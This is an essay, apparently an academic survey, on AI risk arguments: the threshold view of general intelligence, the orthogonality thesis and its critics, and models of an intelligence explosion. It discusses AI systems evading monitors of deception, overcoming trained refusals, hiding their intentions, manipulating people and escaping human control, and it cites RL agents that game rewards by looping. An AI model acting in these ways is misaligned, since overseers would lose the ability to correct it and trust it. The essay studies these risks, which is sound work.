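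By general intelligence he means this breadth of learning, not human-level performance. A machine might have it and still do worse than people at most tasks, because it lacks the specialised abilities that humans evolved for throwing stones or outwitting one another. He also distinguishes it from the g factor, which concerns differences between people. Similarly, someone trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay up at all, rather than why some pigeons fly better than others.

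If Yudkowsky is right, abilities that look unrelated may be hard to separate. An AI that could drive blue cars but not red ones would be difficult to build, because the two tasks are nearly identical. At the other extreme, a program can play perfect tic-tac-toe and do nothing else. He suspects that people underestimate how many tasks are related like driving blue and red cars, because they notice surface differences but can't see the mental work involved. If designing an engine and deceiving its owner share enough of that work, a laboratory can't easily build a system that does only the first.

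This account doesn't require a sharp threshold. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that generality "admits of degrees" in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For example, the program Deep Blue could play only chess, while the methods behind the Go program AlphaGo also worked for chess and Atari games. They add that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality.

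### Ruthenis's mechanism

Ruthenis (2023) argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. He compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computer carry out any possible computation if it has enough time and memory. A machine without this property can't make up for it by running faster.

The mechanism Ruthenis has in mind is a way of planning that can use any new concept as soon as the system forms it. If you forgot everything about tic-tac-toe and were then given the rules and an hour to prepare for a game, you would soon see that the centre is a good square, before playing a round. He thinks other animals can't do this and have to learn from rewards and experience.

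He thinks language models can't do it either. If someone tells a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2, although it has probably never seen the word used as a variable. In his view, the model puts the word into an empty slot in a procedure it learnt in training. With enough such procedures, a model could answer almost any question people ask, even if it couldn't invent a new kind of procedure.

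A system that has the mechanism could therefore behave like one that only approximates it well. Ruthenis later compared the two to a mathematical function and a polynomial that approximates it, which can agree closely over one range and diverge outside it. He also expects a system that has only just acquired the mechanism to be hard to recognise, since its older procedures would still produce most of its behaviour. Humans similarly spent thousands of years hunting and gathering with modern-sized brains before they built cities.

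### The argument in four steps

His argument about risk runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence is a mechanism that a system either has or lacks.
2. Acquiring it greatly expands what a system can do and changes how the system pursues goals.
3. Safety methods that work on systems without the mechanism may therefore fail on systems with it.
4. So weaker systems give little warning of what stronger ones will do.

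Developers might find the part of a model that is active when it deceives people, and monitor or disable that part. Ruthenis expects that a system with the mechanism would then develop new ways of thinking that serve the same purpose and that the monitoring would miss. Developers might also train a model to reject plans that hurt people. He thinks the mechanism could overcome this reflex, much as a person can overcome a phobia through therapy.

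Safety testers often assume that no such threshold lies between one model and the next. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, judged an OpenAI model to be low-risk in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report* of late 2025. One reason was that the model was an "on-trend improvement" on GPT-5, and METR had already concluded that small advances on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous. This inference is sensible if abilities grow gradually, but a threshold between the two models would undermine it.

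The argument works only if general intelligence is a natural kind with a sharp boundary. Boyd's and Slater's accounts are too loose to guarantee such a boundary. Ruthenis needs something closer to essentialism, in which the mechanism defines general intelligence as atomic number defines gold. If general intelligence were several abilities that arrived at different times, a model might become persuasive while still bad at long-term planning. Its clumsy attempts at manipulation would then give people some warning.

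### What separates humans from chimpanzees

The gap between humans and chimpanzees could have arisen without a new planning mechanism. In the comments on Ruthenis's post, cfoster0 argues that other animals also remember, pursue goals and experiment. On this view, the gap arose because language let humans pool what they learnt and pass it on.

A gradual improvement in teaching could have a very large effect. Suppose each generation makes one useful discovery and passes on a fraction *r* of what it knows. The stock of knowledge will settle at 1/(1 − *r*) discoveries, which is 2 if each generation passes on half its knowledge, 10 if it passes on 90%, and 100 if 99%. People in the last case would seem far more intelligent than people in the first, even if their brains planned in the same way.

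Culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees raised in human homes have not learnt to talk. Something about the human brain lets people make use of what others teach them, but this could be greater capacity or a talent for language rather than a general way of planning. Yudkowsky himself allows for a mixture of new algorithms, improved old ones and bigger brains, and he says he doesn't know how many such factors there are. A mixture could make general intelligence a property cluster, but that is no reason to expect a sharp boundary.

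Ruthenis replies that new concepts are useful only to an animal that can plan with them, so language and culture require the mechanism. He therefore considers the two explanations equivalent. But if both predict the same gap, the gap can't be evidence for his explanation over the other.

cfoster0 also points out that Turing-completeness is a very low bar. Some extremely simple systems meet it, and almost all the work of making them useful lies in finding good programs. If general intelligence is similar, AI may have crossed the threshold decades ago, and people have been studying systems on the far side of it ever since.

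### The record to late 2026

One measure of progress is METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time it takes a person, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the original data showed the best models' horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the updated figures, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It forecast slower growth once reinforcement learning, or training by reward, took up a sizable share of spending on computing.

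This is a large increase in the rate of growth rather than a jump. METR also warns that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks, and that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

Progress in mathematics looks more abrupt. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported that some AI results were good enough for professional journals but that none was a "world-beating breakthrough". In May, OpenAI's model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. At the start of August, Willison reported that an internal version of Astra had solved ten problems on which mathematicians had made no progress for at least a decade, though OpenAI didn't say how many others it had tried. The Navier–Stokes solution came in September. Schneier's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* notes that Anthropic had published an attempt at the Riemann hypothesis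 in August. A proof found with AI followed in November.

AI thus went from journal-level results to some of the most famous problems in mathematics within seven months. But there were steps in between, and other fields did not keep pace. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found that discovery had accelerated sharply for security flaws and somewhat for mathematical results, with no dramatic change in optimisation. These observations are loose and cover only public discoveries. Still, a newly acquired general mechanism should eventually speed up all three, so the unevenness is some evidence that no such mechanism had yet made much difference.

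A threshold could still lie ahead. In a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky suggested that systems often contain threshold functions as well as smooth ones. For example, if a plan has 20 steps that must all work, a system that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. A system could therefore go from nearly useless to dangerous at some task without any new mechanism. Developers who measured its reliability at single steps could anticipate this, but they might get no such warning of Ruthenis's threshold.

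### What would count against the mechanism

Ruthenis can accept that AI has improved gradually, because he thinks approximations of general intelligence can keep improving without ever acquiring the mechanism. In *A Bear Case* (2025), he predicted that models up to GPT-6 would bring "nothing paradigm-shifting". He also expected reinforcement learning to help little outside areas where answers are easy to check.

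The first prediction now looks wrong, at least for mathematics. The second has held up better, since computers can check proofs and test software. Ruthenis had also allowed for success in mathematics. In *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, also from 2025, he argued that models could automate formal mathematics without general intelligence, because they can recall obscure theorems that a human mathematician would never have learnt and use far more of them at once. He doubted that they could come up with something like information theory or quantum mechanics.

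It is hard to find a result that Ruthenis couldn't explain in this way. He had written in 2023 that a new game may be little more than a blend of games the model already knows, which could explain Astra's success at unfamiliar games. Physics World describes a model that solved a 60-year-old problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős in less than a page, by a route that human mathematicians had not taken. This is more impressive than repeating a standard technique, but Ruthenis could say that the model combined known ideas.

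A better test would be to train a model only on what people knew at some past date and see whether it could make later discoveries. Ruthenis objected that discoveries made soon after the date may only require combining existing ideas, while most humans would also fail to make much later ones. He granted that some interval in between should work, but didn't know how to choose it.

cfoster0 asked him directly what he would expect to see if there were no sharp threshold. He answered that animals would have stranger minds. For example, people might watch octopuses carry out successful plans and be unable to understand why they worked. But people could also understand octopuses if intelligence were a matter of degree and humans simply had much more of it.

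He has made one prediction that people can check with existing data. He thinks that if language models acquire the mechanism, their time horizons will probably start to grow faster than exponentially, whereas models that only approximate it might stay on the old trend indefinitely. The recent acceleration is therefore slight evidence that they are acquiring it, though heavier spending on reinforcement learning is a simpler explanation. A steady trend would suggest only that these models lack the mechanism, which could still exist.

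The most informative evidence would come from experiments like the one Kearns suggests, in which researchers disable parts of a model. Ruthenis's view would gain support if disabling one component ruined planning in unrelated subjects but left memorised skills intact, and would lose support if planning in different subjects failed separately. Ruthenis thinks detecting the mechanism would require much better tools than researchers have.

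In 2023 he wrote that any system without the dangers he described would be "useless for intellectual progress", but AI systems have since solved famous problems in mathematics. If they did so without the mechanism, systems that lack it can be very useful. If they have it, developers have crossed the threshold and can still study the results, at least for now. Either way, the choice between a useless system and an uncontrollable one is less stark than he thought.

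### A gap that needs no mechanism

The computer scientist Boaz Barak criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for dividing AI too sharply into systems before and after superintelligence. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), he calls this view "anti empirical", because its supporters could dismiss any good result as coming from a system that is not yet superintelligent. He expects AI to pass human level in different skills at different times, and its failures to grow before any is catastrophic.

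The first reply to his post is that gradual progress doesn't remove the most important gap, which is between failures people can learn from and failures that kill them. Another commenter illustrates this by quoting an example from the book's supplement about a co-worker called Bob. Making Bob the mock dictator of a town is a poor test of how he would behave as the real dictator of a country, because the town's residents can still stop him, so he has a reason to behave well whatever his real goals are.

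Barak answers that there will be many Bobs, who will start as interns and gradually take on more senior jobs. To give no warning, they would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Another participant points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so new conditions are not always a reason to expect failure.

The gap between the town and the country is a difference in power, not in how Bob thinks. An AI system could cross a similar gap by getting better at hacking, or because people gave it control of more infrastructure, even if it still planned the same way. Safety methods could then fail without the sort of threshold Ruthenis describes. But this version of the argument supports a weaker conclusion, that tests on weaker systems can't settle whether stronger ones are safe. Barak could still be right that the tests are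 informative, though how informative depends partly on whether AI systems learn to hide their intentions before they can do great harm.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on a single scale of intelligence either. In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, they write that their argument requires only that AI systems improve at an ever-wider range of skills and eventually surpass humans at some skills of immense practical importance.

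Ruthenis concedes that a system without the mechanism might be able to kill everyone. In *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, he imagines language models that automate much of their own development and end up with a baffling mix of abilities. They might do in hours what would take a person a thousand years, yet still get simple sums wrong. He doesn't know whether defeating humanity requires any new ideas, and suggests that familiar kinds of planning might be enough if billions of copies did it at superhuman speed. He would bet against this, and gives the more dramatic versions of the scenario a probability of about 5%. But if it is possible, proving that a model lacks general intelligence would not be enough to show that it is safe.

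## The orthogonality argument and the charge that "intelligence" changes meaning

An AI system able to overpower people would threaten humanity mainly if its goals conflicted with human survival. The best-known arguments for AI risk therefore combine a claim about AI's future capabilities with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the view that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that these arguments use "intelligence" in two senses, and that no single sense makes the whole argument work.

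### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a step towards something else. He claims that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal", so almost every point on the graph is a possible agent. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or calculating digits of pi for ever.

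The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, and so prefers agony on a future Tuesday to the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a side, but points out that the man could still be an excellent planner, and in that sense very intelligent.

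### Two premises and two senses

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard argument as follows:

1. People may realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it (the "singularity claim").
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis).
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think each premise is true, but in a different sense of "intelligence". The singularity claim depends on general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. People can step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing, so a superintelligence should be able to do this too. The orthogonality thesis depends on instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal without questioning it.

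| Premise | Sense it needs | Does it hold in the other sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity claim | General | Doubtful, because a purely instrumental system might never look beyond its task |
| Orthogonality thesis | Instrumental | Doubtful, because a generally intelligent system could reflect on its goal and reject it |

If the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the argument is invalid, like arguing that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark. If they use it in the same sense, Müller and Cannon think one of the premises is false.

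They use game-playing programs to show why instrumental intelligence might not be dangerous. A chess program can beat any human but has no information about anything outside the board. To become a threat, it would have to realise, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off.

They then imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. On the standard view, it could work out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or kill everyone to improve its chances. But it apparently could not work out that stabbing an opponent hurts them, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. If the system can reason far enough beyond the game to plan a bank robbery, they see no reason why it couldn't also consider whether winning is worth it.

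Their other examples support their argument less well. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. But the general is still trying to win the war, so she has changed only an instrumental goal. They also describe an adult who lets a child win at chess because the point is to enjoy the game. That adult already cared about the child's enjoyment. A system could have this kind of flexibility without ever questioning its final goal.

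### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) defends the standard argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

Müller and Cannon list four reasons why reflection might not improve a superintelligence's goals. It might be unable to reflect on them, be able to but never do so, reflect without ever revising them, or revise them without acting on the new ones. Häggström rejects the idea that it might be unable to reflect, because a superintelligence can by definition do any kind of thinking that people can. He also rules out its failing to act on revised goals, because AI researchers use "goal" to mean whatever a system acts to achieve. He leaves open how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals.

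He relies mainly on the possibility that an AI would reflect on its goals and hardly ever revise them. Suppose an AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips considers switching to preserving ecosystems. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch.

Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker would then change its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips than refusing.

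*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. An agent that has given up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't neglecting anything its goals require. This may show that changing goals is not irrational, but it doesn't give the paperclip maker a reason to change. While it still wants to make paperclips, it will judge every plan by how well it serves that goal, including any plan to alter itself.

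Häggström also answers the charge that the line between the Go system's thoughts is arbitrary. He distinguishes being able to consider a statement from being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Similarly, if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then killing everyone does not have negative utility when the number of wins stays the same, so a superintelligent Go player would not believe that it does.

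Müller and Cannon meant something different by "overall utility". Müller, answering questions about the paper on the forum LessWrong under the name VCM, explained that they meant pleasure and the absence of pain, as Jeremy Bentham did. Häggström's answer to this is that the Go player could know that killing everyone would destroy a great deal of pleasure and still not care.

### Understanding an argument and acting on it

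The dispute therefore depends on whether an agent that understands why its goal is bad will be motivated to change it. On the forum, Müller said that the orthogonality thesis, as he and Cannon interpret it, implies that an agent can't consider whether a world with less pain is better. A reader replied that agents can consider whatever they like without it motivating them. The reader is right about Bostrom's version, which concerns the goals an agent can have rather than what it can think about.

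If philosophers spent a year explaining to the Go player why other things matter more than Go, it could learn to restate their arguments better than they can, find the mistakes in the weak ones and predict which would persuade a particular person. It would then go back to Go, because nothing it had learnt would give it a motive to stop. People can be like this about smaller matters, and may understand exactly why others love cricket without wanting to watch a match.

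Müller and Cannon could reply that this system isn't generally intelligent, because it doesn't respond to good reasons. But that would make suitable motives part of the definition of general intelligence, and a system that didn't meet it could be just as dangerous. They could instead say that nobody could build such a system, but then they would have to explain why understanding must produce a motive.

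According to Häggström, such an explanation would require that objective moral truths exist (moral realism), that a sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and that knowing them would move the agent to act on them (a form of moral internalism). He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it is true, but admits that if it is, his paperclip argument fails, because that argument assumes that an intelligent agent can keep the goal of making paperclips.

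In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung reports a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The true figure is probably lower, since realists are, in Dung's view, more likely than others to reject internalism.

Dung argues that a superintelligence wouldn't be safe even if internalism were true. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice but feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong. In the same way, an AI might state that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalists would conclude that it had not made a genuine moral judgement, but this wouldn't make it any less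 dangerous.

This reply is strong against an argument from the meaning of moral judgement, but weaker against the idea that intelligence and good motives develop together. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence that moral learning and other learning depend on each other. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That is a good reason to doubt that intelligence and values are separate in animals, but the values need not be kind, since a tiger learns what it needs to know to catch deer.

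In natural-kind terms, the question is whether good motives belong to the same cluster as planning, learning and reasoning. If they did, evidence of general intelligence would also be evidence of good motives. The factor studies of AI models can't settle this, because they measure models' abilities rather than their motives. Even a perfect score on a test of moral reasoning would show only that a model can reason well about morality.

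Reflection could also make an AI more dangerous. In an interview with Blackman in *Existentialist Risk*, the philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen argue that AGI would be free to reject any values people gave it. A system that started with good goals could then reason its way to bad ones. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) consider one possible route, through arguments that cast doubt on values by appealing to their evolutionary origins.

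Müller said on the forum that he and Cannon assume the results of reflection are "not random". But results that aren't random can still be terrible for people. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best. Häggström points to a similar case in Bostrom's 2014 book. If pleasure were the only good, a perfectly moral AI might turn all matter, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Reflection would protect humanity only if it led to moral conclusions that favour human survival and the AI acted on them.

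### The argument with one sense throughout

Müller and Cannon are right that both premises must apply to the same system. On the forum, Müller made this explicit by restating the argument so that it requires a realistic prospect of a system that is out of human control and can have any goal. He also accepted that the argument may not need a superintelligence to be definitely out of control, since a serious chance of this is enough for a risk.

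Both premises can use the same sense if "broad instrumental intelligence" means skill at finding means to ends across many domains. The argument then becomes:

1. People may build an AI system with enough broad instrumental intelligence to escape their control.
2. Broad instrumental intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
3. Whatever else the system must understand in order to escape control will not give it a motive to abandon a harmful goal.
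4. So an AI system could escape human control and keep pursuing a harmful goal.

The argument adds premise 3 because a system that manipulates people probably has to understand their moral beliefs. Moral understanding, as well as planning ability, therefore has to be independent of goals. Häggström and Dung give good reasons to accept this premise, although it would be false if the Moral Realism Tall Order were true.

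Müller doubts premise 1 because he thinks purely instrumental intelligence would be "very limited". A chess program's intelligence is limited in this way, but a system can look anywhere in the world for means to its end without asking whether the end is good. A company's lawyers may use psychology, accounting and politics to win a case, and never ask whether the company deserves to win. Dung adds that an AI might be able to overpower humanity without being superintelligent, if it surpassed people in some strategically important domains. Premise 1 therefore requires one system, or several working together, to have enough of the right abilities, but it doesn't require general intelligence to be a single capacity.

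Müller has a better objection to the way people imagine such systems. They picture themselves inside the machine with a strange goal and ask what they would do, which may be a poor guide to how a real machine would behave. Häggström's paperclip maker has one goal, knows exactly what it is and compares every plan against it. Häggström thinks people change their goals partly because they lack this clarity. An AI with vague or conflicting goals might change them too.

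Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong, who has also defended the orthogonality thesis, with an idea that covers such cases. An AI's goals might shift over time and then settle at one of a limited number of stable points. Developers would then have less freedom to choose its goals than the orthogonality thesis suggests, and their main task would be to find starting goals that lead to a good stable point.

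### Possible goals and likely goals

The repaired argument still shows only that a dangerous AI is possible. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong likewise argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, but this doesn't show which of these agents developers will build, or how many. Bostrom notes that his thesis concerns logical possibility, not how easy it would be to give a superintelligence a particular goal.

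The thesis's name may cause confusion, because people also use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". If an AI's goals were chosen at random from all possible goals, they would very likely be incompatible with human survival. But developers don't choose goals at random, and most of them would try to avoid goals that threaten their own survival.

AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* distinguishes a minimal reading of orthogonality from a stronger one. On the minimal reading, good goals don't automatically follow from an AI's abilities, so researchers should work on both. On the stronger reading, powerful AI is very likely to have harmful goals without fundamental breakthroughs. The classic arguments generally rely on the stronger reading, which needs its own evidence.

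*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes more modestly that, because intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular goals, people who are about to deploy an intelligent system shouldn't be extremely confident that its goals are safe. This justifies careful testing, but it doesn't justify predicting disaster.

One reason Bostrom gave for expecting bad goals was that it would probably be technically easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about digits of pi than one with human values. This was plausible if programmers had to write the goals by hand, but it is less plausible for language models, which learn a great deal about human values from text. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites their consistently high moral understanding as a reason they are less likely to exploit badly worded instructions. A model that understands a request for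 paperclips won't think that its user wants the Earth turned into them, though this doesn't show that the model cares what its user wants.

Dung gives evidence that unintended goals arise in practice. Some systems trained by reinforcement learning to play video games have learned to collect rewards without playing as intended, such as by moving in circles indefinitely. They were highly skilled at something pointless, which is roughly what one would expect if the orthogonality thesis were true. However, Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could also produce the ability to solve many complex real-world problems. A system rewarded for moving in circles, for example, probably wouldn't learn law or engineering.

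Häggström argues that uncertainty about moral realism lowers the risk without removing it. For example, if someone gives the Moral Realism Tall Order a 30% chance of being true and is sure that a moral AI would spare humanity, a risk that would otherwise be 10% falls to 7%. Häggström himself estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at about 10%, but he bases this on a book-length case rather than on the orthogonality thesis alone.

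## The intelligence explosion: which ability has to feed back on itself

An AI system needs certain abilities to pursue a harmful goal against people's wishes. Some people expect those abilities to arrive very suddenly, in an "intelligence explosion". They think that once AI systems can do AI research, each generation will build a better one, and progress will soon be too fast for people to respond. The argument can start from an ability much narrower than general intelligence, even though the name suggests that general intelligence is what grows.

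### From Good to Chalmers

The statistician I. J. Good gave the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

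His definition guarantees that the machine designs better than any person, but not that its successors will keep improving. It is also stricter than the argument requires. A machine that designed brilliant AI systems but wrote dull poems wouldn't be ultraintelligent, yet it might still start an intelligence explosion.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls the missing step the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without it, the improvements could shrink toward zero. For example, if a 10% improvement led to a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

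Chalmers then shows how to state the argument without referring to intelligence. The argument needs a self-amplifying capacity, G, meaning that systems with more G can create systems with proportionately more G again. People must be able to build a system with more G than they have. A large enough rise in G must also raise another capacity, H, that people care about. For example, G could be programming ability, and H could be the ability to do science or wage war. The first system in the chain could be well below human level overall, as long as it could improve itself.

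This version separates two premises. The feedback premise is that some ability helps to produce more of itself. The transfer premise is that other important abilities grow along with it. In Good's version, intelligence fills both roles, so it is easy to miss that the argument also needs a transfer premise.

Chalmers's argument requires only weak transfer between abilities. It would be enough for a system's persuasiveness to double each time its programming ability grew a hundredfold, because programming ability could in principle keep growing until the system was as persuasive as the argument requires. The premise fails only if persuasiveness levels off or doesn't depend on programming ability at all. Chalmers called the strength of such correlations a "substantive open question", but he suspected that enough of them would hold to make an explosion interesting. He thought the most likely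 obstacle to an explosion was a choice by people, or by the AI systems themselves, not to continue it.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that AI might approach the human level. He doubts that its intelligence would then grow fast enough for long enough to support the claim that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers that claim extraordinary and so in need of extraordinary evidence.

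His best objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount led to fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because the research effort behind each doubling grew eighteenfold over that period. An AI doing research would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

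Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, because one slow step can hold up a whole process. He expects physical limits too, because chips need energy and the smallest transistors are already about ten atoms across. Lastly, he argues that large increases in computing power have produced modest increases in performance. For instance, the computing power used for chess, Go and weather forecasting has grown exponentially, but performance has improved linearly.

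This last objection depends on the scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. An extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a program whose rating rises steadily has odds that grow exponentially, and neither description is more correct. Chalmers had already conceded that rescaling a measure of intelligence could make his argument fail. Claims about how fast "intelligence" grows therefore mean little unless someone specifies the units.

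Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is more damaging to the idea of a single general ability. Chalmers supported proportionality by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. He suggested that a small difference in design ability led to a huge difference in what they designed. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of a field, when discoveries were easiest. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. If so, design ability and intelligence are different, and the example supports at most a feedback premise about design ability.

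He finds a similar weakness in Bostrom's 2014 argument. Bostrom took the rate of progress to be the effort applied to improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he called recalcitrance. To produce an explosion, he supposed that recalcitrance falls as AI improves. He supported this by assuming that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. The eighteenfold rise in chip research shows that the effort was far from constant.

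*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes to philosophical critics that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but argues that self-improvement could still change AI's abilities within a short time in ways that matter for safety. Retreating to this weaker claim seems reasonable. If AI research went ten times faster for two years and then slowed down, Thorstad could be right about the long run, but people would have had two years to deal with twenty years of progress.

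### More researchers against harder problems

Diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion if AI adds research effort faster than the problems get harder. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, compare the two with a formula from the economics of innovation. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the research effort that goes into improving it. Then:

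growth rate of *A* ∝ *E*^λ · *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 52% faster, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, software that is twice as good improves about 29% more slowly for the same effort.

While people do the research, *E* depends mostly on how many researchers a laboratory hires. If AI does all the research, *E* grows with *A*. For example, if better software halves the computing needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. With *E* proportional to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β), and each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Doublings therefore get faster if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1 and slower if it is less than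 1.

Here are two cases in which the first doubling takes a year:

| λ | β | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 times | 6.4 months | 7.5 years |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.11 times | 31 months | 17 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better in both cases. The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and a small change in β is enough to switch between the two. Even in the accelerating case, the ten doublings take years. The pace depends on the difference between λ and β and on how long the first doubling takes.

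Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research, with central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. However, the 90% intervals for two areas include values below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Using the average estimates (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01) and a first doubling of 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues calculate that fully automated research would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

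The estimated λ of 1.40 is a reason for caution. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, and 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Perhaps some of the gains attributed to researchers came from computing power, which grew rapidly over the same period. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this could make *r* too high. Even if *r* is right, the estimated pace may be wrong, since the tenfold acceleration would take about three years with the same *r* but a λ of 0.6.

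Other errors could make estimates of *r* too low. Most leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. They also treat better AI researchers as equivalent to more of them, though one brilliant researcher might find what any number of mediocre ones would miss.

### How much of the research AI does

The formula assumes that AI does all the research, which it doesn't yet. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's engineers went from writing all their own code, to using chatbots for short snippets, to using agents that edit whole files. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%.

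Code is only one part of research, so the second figure is more informative. If that 26% of the work took no time and the rest went at its old pace, the whole would go only 1.35 times faster. But AI also helps with the rest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, though people can easily misjudge how much it helps them.

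Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is now. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Making AI software about 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's index by 6.5 points. They assume that research effort and efficiency have been growing at the same rate, so the feedback loop sustains itself only if a 6.5-point gain also multiplies research effort by about 2.7, or roughly 15% a point. They roughly estimate that each point has raised research effort by 9% since coding agents appeared. The loop therefore speeds up AI research but is not yet strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or computing power, though they think it is getting stronger.

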